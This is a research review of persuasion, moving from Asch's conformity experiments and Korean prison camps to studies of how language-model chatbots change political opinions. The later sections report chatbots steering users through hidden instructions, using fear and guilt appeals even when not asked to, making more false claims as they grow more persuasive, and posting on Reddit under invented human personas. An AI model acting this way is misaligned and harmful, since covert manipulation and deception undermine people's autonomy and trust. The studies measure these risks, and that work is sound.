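Cults and prison cells surround a person with people who all agree. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch measured the effect of such agreement alone. A student sat with several others and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were secretly working for Asch, and in twelve of the eighteen rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who judge such lines alone are wrong less than 1 percent of the time. In those twelve rounds, the students gave the group's wrong answer 37 percent of the time, although about a quarter never did.

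Schein cited Asch to support his claim that the unanimous view of several other people is "virtually impossible to resist psychologically". This overstates Asch's result, since the students resisted more often than not. Months in a cell may well weaken resistance more than a few minutes in a laboratory, but Asch's experiment can't show by how much.

One opponent had hardly any effect, two produced errors in 14 percent of answers and three in 32 percent, and adding more made little difference. Agreement among the opponents mattered far more than their number. If a single other person gave the right answer, the student's errors fell to about a quarter of what they had been, and even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority reduced errors considerably. Conformity dropped by about two-thirds when students could write their answers privately, so many of them did not believe what they were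 saying aloud. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found a similar error rate. They also found that groups could sway the political opinions that people expressed.

Asch's dissenter helps explain why captors and recruiters worked so hard to keep people apart. In the Korean camps, the Chinese removed any prisoner who began to emerge as a leader and let the others know there were informers among them. The Unification Church kept Molko away from the other guests at his first dinner, and when his parents flew in to see him, members stayed in the room.

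A single chatbot is only one voice, but software could supply the rest of a majority. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues warn that one operator could soon run thousands of AI accounts that pose as people, remember earlier conversations and coordinate to fake a consensus. If Asch's findings on group size also apply to AI accounts, four are enough to put group pressure on one person. Ten thousand accounts could then pressure 2,500 people at a time, or more if each account joined several conversations.

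The article is a forecast, and the evidence for it is still fragmentary. Yang and Menczer (2023) found 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. They noticed the accounts because some had posted the model's refusals by mistake. The study did not show that the accounts had persuaded anyone. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, people who discussed social issues with several AI agents felt more pressure, and changed their opinions more, than people who heard the same content from one agent. However, when Vollmer and colleagues (2018) repeated Asch's test with a group of small robots, children aged seven to nine often copied the robots' wrong answers, but adults did not. Adults may be less resistant to accounts they think are human.

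A swarm would also have difficulty keeping real people out. On a public network, anyone can reply that the consensus is wrong, and Asch's results suggest that one such reply could relieve much of the pressure to conform. The danger is probably greater in a private group chat, where the target might be the only human.

### The conditions for strong influence

The best evidence that influence can overpower a person's judgement comes from places that combined isolation, dependence, control of information and severe consequences for leaving. Isolation did damage even without any doctrine. Schein thought that much of the prisoners' collaboration in Korea was unwitting, because a man who could not trust his friends had nobody to ask whether signing a petition was a mistake. Dependence could be complete, as it was for manacled civilians whose cellmates had to feed them. The camps controlled information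 by stocking only pro-Communist reading and holding back letters unless they were harmless or contained bad news. Men who asked about their mail were told that none had come, and could conclude that their families had forgotten them. Leaving could mean death for a prisoner or the loss of every friend for a cult member.

Nobody has tested these conditions separately. In the prisons they came with cold, hunger and fear, and cults without any of those had much weaker results. The effects also tended to fade once the conditions ended, as they did for most of the soldiers who came home. To judge whether months of private conversation with a chatbot can recreate enough of these conditions to harm someone, we have to look at the records of people who were harmed. An adult who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes and then goes back to friends, newspapers and other websites experiences none of these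 conditions, so if that person's mind changes, something in the conversation itself must have caused it.

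## How far do conversations with language models change minds, and what does tailoring add?

Researchers use paid volunteers to isolate the effect of a short conversation, and most experiments follow the same design. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each participant to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side or to a control group, which usually chats with a model about something neutral. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

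Experiments need a control group because people's answers drift even when nobody argues with them. If the average rating rises from 40 to 52 after the persuasive conversation and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the conversation accounts for ten of the twelve points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike except by chance, so the experimenter can conclude that the conversation caused the difference. But a ten-point average could mean that everybody moved by ten points or that one person in five moved by fifty, and nobody can tell what a particular participant would have answered without the conversation. The design is therefore good for showing that such conversations change minds, which lawyers call general causation, but poor for showing that one changed a particular person's mind, which they call specific causation.

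### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three such experiments to find out why some versions of a chatbot persuade people more than others. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version moved opinion by 9.4 points.

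Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in initial training. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learnt to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also did their own post-training, using a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. One open model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The large commercial models gained only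 about 0.6 points on average. The procedure is a nearly pure case of what Klenk calls carelessness, because the second model scored replies only by their predicted effect on opinion, regardless of whether they were true.

Instructions also mattered. When researchers told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the models moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points they achieved when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", which draws out the listener's own experiences, both did worse than the basic instruction to persuade, despite their good reputation among psychologists. Persuasion seems to have depended on the quantity of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims explained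 44 percent of the differences in persuasion between versions.

The versions that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. The researchers had a model with web access check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 percent of the claims accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who started out opposed, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

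Falsehood doesn't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up its information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," said David Rand, one of the researchers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep producing facts probably runs short of good ones. If so, a rule requiring accuracy would leave a persuasive chatbot with fewer claims to make, but this method of persuasion would still work.

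### Voters in three countries

Candidates are a harder test of chatbot persuasion than policies, because many voters have already picked a side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. After about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

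The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. In Canada, people who had talked with a chatbot arguing for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, were 8.4 points more likely to choose him than those who had talked with one arguing for his Conservative rival, Pierre Poilievre. That gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. Among those who talked with Carney's chatbot, his support rose by 5 points. In the United States, the corresponding gap for Harris was only 3.1 points.

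Some of the Canadian chatbots had instructions to argue without facts. Support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points when the chatbot could use facts and by 2.5 points when it couldn't, though the same restriction made no clear difference for Carney. All the participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so the effect doesn't depend on concealment. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims for the right-wing candidates. A company that rented the same chatbot to every party on the same terms could therefore give voters worse information about one side without intending to.

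### Models against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that directly compared how well models and people persuade. The average difference was negligible, at 0.02 standard deviations. But chance could not explain about 76 percent of the variation between the results, so the average is a poor guide to any one situation. It is also out of date, because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the comparisons tested single written messages rather than conversations.

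In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They also moved it 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public. Among listeners who initially opposed the assigned position, 48 percent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

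Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They read the model's instructions, practised against it, and looked up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could be chance. The model normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly. When the researchers then made it wait about a minute and a half and write about 55 words, as the debaters did, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

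In its slower form, the model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This fits the earlier finding about information, but the restriction changed both the speed and the length of the replies, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Listeners were also bad at noticing errors. Whether they thought a speaker had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the speaker's claims that were false. This result is somewhat hard to reconcile with Mercier's theory of open vigilance. A listener may well question one surprising claim, but is unlikely to question 37 of them in 15 minutes.

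Most of the models' effect had worn off when the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months. It had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A campaign that has one conversation with a voter in spring can therefore expect it to have little effect by November, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day may never go months without contact, so the effect may not fade.

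### Manipulative tactics

In Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues asked 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India to make a decision about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third of them read cards that favoured one option. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, which had a covert goal of steering them towards one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

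The researchers counted the tactics only in the conversations about policy. They found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it did not. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, but the manipulative version did not change them significantly more than the other.

Results in the other domains were mixed. Instructing the model to manipulate made it better at strengthening people's existing preferences about investments, but not at reversing them. With supplements, the instructions made it better at reversing preferences. Without them, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference for a supplement. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests its model only on Americans may learn little about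 its effects elsewhere.

The 8.8 percent is the more troubling figure under a rule about process, because nobody had asked for manipulation in those conversations. It is of little use under a rule about outcomes, since using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably go with greater success.

### From opinion to action

Agreeing with a statement in a survey doesn't require a person to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether conversations with language models could persuade people to sign real petitions on eight causes, from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. The two experiments involved 14,779 adults in the UK. They counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised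 the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised the signing rate least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and help with planning when and how to act, raised it by 23.7 points. Across the versions of the chatbot, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. They had only fifteen versions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

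Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did. Experiments that measure only opinions will therefore miss a chatbot's ability to get people to act on what they already believe. Ruth, for example, hardly needed persuading that her husband was a gifted engineer, and the damage began when the chatbot urged her to file for a patent.

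A signature is still a small step compared with spending $60,000. The closest experimental evidence about money comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest with human persuaders, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, raised the average gift by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

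### A short warning

Warning people beforehand can make these conversations less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. All participants then talked with a model prompted to change their minds about housing policy or another political question. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48 percent. Also telling people which way the model would argue did not clearly increase the protection, and the warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

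The study had no neutral conversation for comparison, and the model nearly always argued against what the participant already thought, so some of the change in the unwarned group may be ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale. This affects the exact percentage but not the finding that the warning helped, because the researchers randomly chose who saw it.

Warnings seem to protect shoppers less than they protect people discussing politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers warned some participants that the chatbot would promote certain products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". The rate of successful persuasion fell by only 5.7 percentage points, to 55.5 percent, and the drop could be due to chance. Perhaps people have learnt to ignore the label, or perhaps a warning works best on someone who already knows an opposing argument, as most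 people do about politics but few do about household products. Someone suing a company for failing to warn them could cite the political result as evidence that a warning would have helped, and the company would cite the commercial result in reply.

Distrust of a model can also make people less likely to give up mistaken beliefs. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive with people who had reason to think it was politically biased. A warning that led people to check a model's claims would be better than one that led them to dismiss the model, but nobody has yet shown how to write one.

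### Tailoring to a profile

A chatbot can tailor what it says to a profile of the user, its memory of earlier conversations, or the user's replies in the current one. Most fears about microtargeting concern the profile. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that a profile made a large difference. In the study, 900 participants held short timed debates against another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

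With those six facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent after the debate by 81 percent, compared with a human opponent who lacked them. The corresponding rise in probability is smaller. If 30 percent of people would have agreed more after debating a person, about 44 percent would after debating GPT-4. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a person, and human debaters did not clearly benefit from having them.

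Other researchers have mostly found little or no benefit from tailoring. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts showed 8,587 people single messages from GPT-4 and found no clear gain. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) covered immigration and politics in schools, and compared a generic message, a tailored message and six-turn conversations. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested charity appeals short enough for a social media post, including some deliberately tailored to the wrong sort of reader. In their 2025 UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and also trained models on that information plus nine personal details. In Poland, Lin and colleagues left out the tailoring for some participants.

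| Study | Basis for tailoring | Format | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six personal facts | Timed debate | Large, but only just statistically significant against GPT-4 without the facts |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Personal and political facts | One message | None clear |
| Argyle and colleagues | Answers to a survey | One message | None clear, in a design that could detect two points |
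| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinion, reasons and personal details | Conversation | 0.43 points |
| Lin and colleagues (Poland) | Personal information | Conversation | None clear on choice of candidate |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Short appeal | None in one experiment; about a quarter of a cent per appeal in the other |

The Polish result has one exception. Supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the centrist candidate, became more likely to say they would vote after talking with his chatbot, and this effect was about 5 points weaker without tailoring. His opponent's supporters showed no such pattern, so it may be a chance result of making many comparisons.

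Part of the disagreement is probably chance. The estimate by Salvi and colleagues rests on about 150 people who debated a GPT-4 that had their personal details, and its margin of error runs from 26 to 161 percent. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The format may also matter. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose the right argument, whereas a chatbot that makes 25 claims will probably include one that suits the listener even without tailoring.

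Demographic facts may also be a poor guide to what will persuade somebody, and a wrong guess can make a message seem less persuasive than a generic one. In the second experiment by Caffier and colleagues, readers rated both generic and correctly tailored appeals from GPT-4.5 at about 4.9 out of 7 for persuasiveness, but rated appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person at 4.55. Psychological traits may be more useful. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones did.

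### Memory and live replies

A chatbot could learn much more about a person from months of conversation than a profile contains. *Tailored to you* reports a modest test of this, using advice about relationships rather than politics. For five consecutive days, 992 people talked with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day. For some, the model had summaries of their earlier conversations. For others, it had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. For the rest, it had no information about them.

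Participants felt closer to the model with each session, and rated it more competent and useful, by about the same amount in all groups. The researchers attribute this to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone talked to a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day.

Participants' personal disclosures grew faster in number when the model remembered earlier conversations, and these participants later accepted somewhat more of an AI's plausible suggestions, though no more of its impossible ones. Yet after the first session, people in both tailored groups were less inclined to follow the advice than people who used the plain model. The model with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on in that session, so its instructions to personalise replies may have been enough to put people off.

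By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. Comfort with human advisers fell among those who used the plain model or the one with a memory, but not among those who used the one with the questionnaire. The changes were small, and nobody measured them beyond the five days. They still deserve a longer study, because turning away from other people was one of the conditions under which prisons and cults influenced people most.

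A chatbot can also adapt to signals the user did not choose to send. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Participants moved towards GPT-4 Turbo's position in 53 percent of conversations when the model received these measurements, and in 26 percent when it did not. The sample is tiny, and the model that received the measurements was also told to judge the person's state and adjust its tone, which may explain part of the difference.

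Ordinary chatbots adapt mainly to what the user types. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much this adds to persuasion by having some people read a 200-word message instead of talking with the model. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than through the message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. These gains, about 3 and 3.6 points, are seven or eight times what the same researchers found for tailoring to personal information.

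Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear advantage for conversation. But all their methods moved opinion by only 2.5 to 4 points. A 41 to 52 percent gain on a three-point effect would be about a point and a half, too little for their design to detect reliably. Their experiment also complicates the claim that information accounts for all of the persuasion. In one type of conversation, GPT-4 offered no new facts or arguments and only encouraged people to explore their own reasons for thinking differently, yet their opinions still moved.

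A conversation is also longer than a 200-word message, so some of its advantage may come from the number of claims it contains. A cleaner test would compare people who talk with the model to people who read a transcript of someone else's conversation with it. The readers would see as many claims but get no replies to their own objections, so any difference in how far the two groups changed their minds would show how much those replies add.

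Present evidence suggests that personalization persuades much more through the conversation than through a profile of the user. Users ask what they want to know and get a reply to each doubt as it occurs to them. A law that only stopped companies from using personal data to tailor political messages would leave most of this influence in place, because users supply the relevant information as they type.

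## Does the influence reach people in ordinary use, and how does it compare with mass media?

Outside experiments, people choose what to discuss with a chatbot, so a company that wanted to change their political views would have to work its arguments into conversations about other subjects, such as holidays or tax returns. In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot to do this and gave it to American voters for about three months.

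### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The platform worked much like ChatGPT, with web search and a voice mode, and people who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, participants did small paid tasks on it, such as planning a trip, so they would get used to it and trust it.

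The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. The first group, of 1,422 people, used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. The second, of 1,106, used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. For eight weeks, participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

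Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot could raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was already discussing a related topic, such as jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers picked basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday conversations lead to it.

Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued for. The single overt conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one survey question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. The hidden arguments changed the vote by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true change may be zero. The overt conversation changed it by 21 points.

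Part of the gap comes from timing. People in the overt group answered the questions immediately after their conversation, while many in the hidden group had last encountered an argument days or weeks earlier. Among participants who had given the chatbot an opening to argue in the 24 hours before the final survey, the hidden arguments had an effect of about 0.10, though participants were not randomly assigned to that subgroup. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey because the hidden effect was so small, and therefore can't say how much of the overt effect lasted. If two-fifths of it had lasted a month, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, the remainder would still have been about four times the hidden effect.

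### Exposure times acceptance

Velez and colleagues explain the result with an old idea from the political scientist John Zaller: a message has to reach people before they can accept it. For a whole population,

average effect = share of people who receive the message × effect on those who receive it.

The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard it.

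Reaching people was surprisingly hard. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then put an economic news story in every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, only 60 percent had seen a mention. Basic income came up in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

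But low exposure explains only a factor of two in the tenfold gap. The other factor of five comes from acceptance, because even the people who heard the argument changed their minds far less than those who had the overt conversation. The hidden mentions had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Hearing more of them did not seem to make them more persuasive. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but did not change their minds any more than the bottom third did.

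A smaller test during the familiarisation period suggests that hidden persuasion can have a moderate effect when users are already discussing the subject, as they often are with health or money. The researchers paid participants to talk to a chatbot about social media, and secretly told the chatbot either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. About 0.10 remained after three weeks, and almost nothing after nine.

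Users who received the hidden arguments were less willing to keep using the platform and to recommend it to a friend, both by 0.11 standard deviations. However, they sent about as many messages as other users and trusted the platform just as much. Velez and colleagues think the reduced willingness would make secret persuasion costly for a company. It may, but the users were paid to stay, so the experiment can't show whether they would have left otherwise.

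The researchers say their estimate could be too high or too low. They chose an easy issue, paid people to chat and added features that created openings for persuasion, all of which probably made persuasion easier than in practice. But they kept the instruction mild and did not train the model to be more persuasive, as a determined company could. Participants had also used the chatbot for only a month before the arguments began, and the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive information.

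### How often people bring up politics

*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 5.75 percent of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. Only about one conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower definition of politics and put it at about half a percent of conversations in April and May, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3 percent of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

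The share rises when people have a decision to make. It grew by about 20 percent in states that held primaries in May, according to Free Systems. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 percent of American conversations on Election Day in November were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in the earlier sample. An average over the whole year therefore understates how much people consult a chatbot when its answer could affect a vote.

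People were also much more likely to ask for help choosing in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters in these contests often know little about the candidates and have no party label to go by, so they have few reasons to resist a suggestion. Voters may also want tactical advice in prominent races. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from advancing in a mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Unlike a campaign ad, this advice reached a voter who had asked for it.

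### What a chatbot remembers about a voter

A chatbot can slant such an answer even if nobody has instructed it to. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the four days before the midterms, a browser extension submitted questions about candidates, policies and voting through each participant's own account. It asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

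The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT's answers to the same question can vary. The researchers measured how much answers differed under the same memory setting, and counted only the difference between answers with and without memory that exceeded this variation. Two language models rated the slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican), without information about which answers had used memory.

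Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on that scale. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright endorsement, both with memory on. One went to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy, and the answer without memory was neutral. The slant generally came from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly differed.

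These results are preliminary and describe what ChatGPT wrote, not whether it changed anyone's vote. The number of people affected is also uncertain. In surveys cited by the Princeton team, between 8 and 40 percent of American adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on the question. But by default, ChatGPT leaned slightly towards what its users probably already thought, unlike the chatbot in the eight-week experiment.

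### The price of a voter's attention

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to pay for exposure. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the cost estimate that Simon cites. In two experiments with more than 10,000 people, a conversation with Claude was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a real campaign advertisement. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and the video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks. The researchers then bought advertisements inviting people to chat, to estimate the cost of a conversation.

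| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chat with someone recruited by an advertisement on Facebook's parent company, Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat with a paid member of a survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

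The comparison assumes that the chatbot keeps all of its survey effect in the real world, while videos keep only 1 percent. Chen and colleagues asked twelve experts how much of a video's effect would last outside a survey, and used the lowest answer rather than the median, which was 14 percent. At 14 percent, videos would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. Some difference is fair, because a person who types replies is at least paying attention. But the conversations would have to keep between half and three-quarters of their effect outside the survey to cost no more than $100 per persuaded voter. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect outside the survey, since people who came through the advertisements engaged less than the survey site's members.

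They also doubted that the method would work at scale. Of 8,253 people shown an offer of $1 to talk to the chatbot, only 73 sent it two or more messages. Showing the offer to 130 million Americans would win perhaps 57,000 votes.

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms tried using AI to text voters instead. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that can hold thousands of text conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the political texting business expect the technology to transform campaigns, while others think that texts annoy voters and that AI will not change this.

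Tailored advertisements have so far disappointed in live use. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) had three language models write advertisements for four demographic groups and ran them on Meta's platforms. The tailored versions attracted no more engagement than generic ones, and some groups engaged less with them. Survey ratings of the advertisements did not always match how users responded to them on the platforms. Meta's algorithm decides who sees an advertisement, and cues in the text unexpectedly shifted delivery towards the intended group by up to 8 percent, even without targeting instructions. The study measured engagement rather than opinion, so it can't rule out that tailored messages changed the minds of people who never clicked.

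### A forum where people asked for arguments

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. They award a symbol called a delta to replies they find convincing. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies there through accounts that appeared to belong to people.

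In *Can AI Change Your View?*, 17 percent of generic AI replies earned a delta, compared with 3 percent of the human replies used as a baseline. For some posts, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. Replies tailored to these guesses earned a delta 18 percent of the time, so the profile added almost nothing. A third version, trained on replies that had earned deltas, succeeded 9 percent of the time.

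The sixfold advantage over humans is less certain than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI reply, but not to AI or human replies. They skipped posts that required recent knowledge, and a model chose the best of 16 drafts for each reply. They commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were still up. People can also award a delta to acknowledge a good point politely. Even so, the forum's users were unpaid and didn't know they were in an experiment, and none of them suggested during the trial that AI had written the replies.

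The researchers had not asked the forum's members for consent either. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the community afterwards. When the moderators made the study public in April 2025, many members were furious. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and some of the accounts had invented personal histories, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would pursue legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the results in a journal.

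The members objected to the deception itself, a process harm in Akbulut and colleagues' terms, so they did not need to show that the replies had persuaded them of anything false. The case also illustrates a problem for the whole field. People behave most naturally when they don't know about an experiment, but then they can't consent to it.

### Advertising, canvassing and cable news

During the 2016 presidential campaign, the political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck randomly assigned people to watch campaign advertisements in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, much the same shift as eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income produced. The effect was small regardless of the advertisement's sponsor, message or audience. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*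 corrects eight figures in the published article but none of its conclusions.

People who watch an advertisement in a survey are still, in a sense, forced to see it. Kalla and Broockman (2018) studied real campaigns, combining 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found exceptions when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters, or when a campaign contacted people long before the election, though that early effect faded. Most of the evidence concerned mail, phone calls and visits. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online advertising in a field experiment in which the advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the vote in the targeted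 precincts.

An average effect near zero can hide effects on particular groups. The study *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticises research on digital platforms for focusing on average effects when campaigns target specific groups. If a message keeps some people at home and brings as many others out to vote, the average effect is zero even though both groups changed their behaviour. The same criticism applies to most chatbot experiments.

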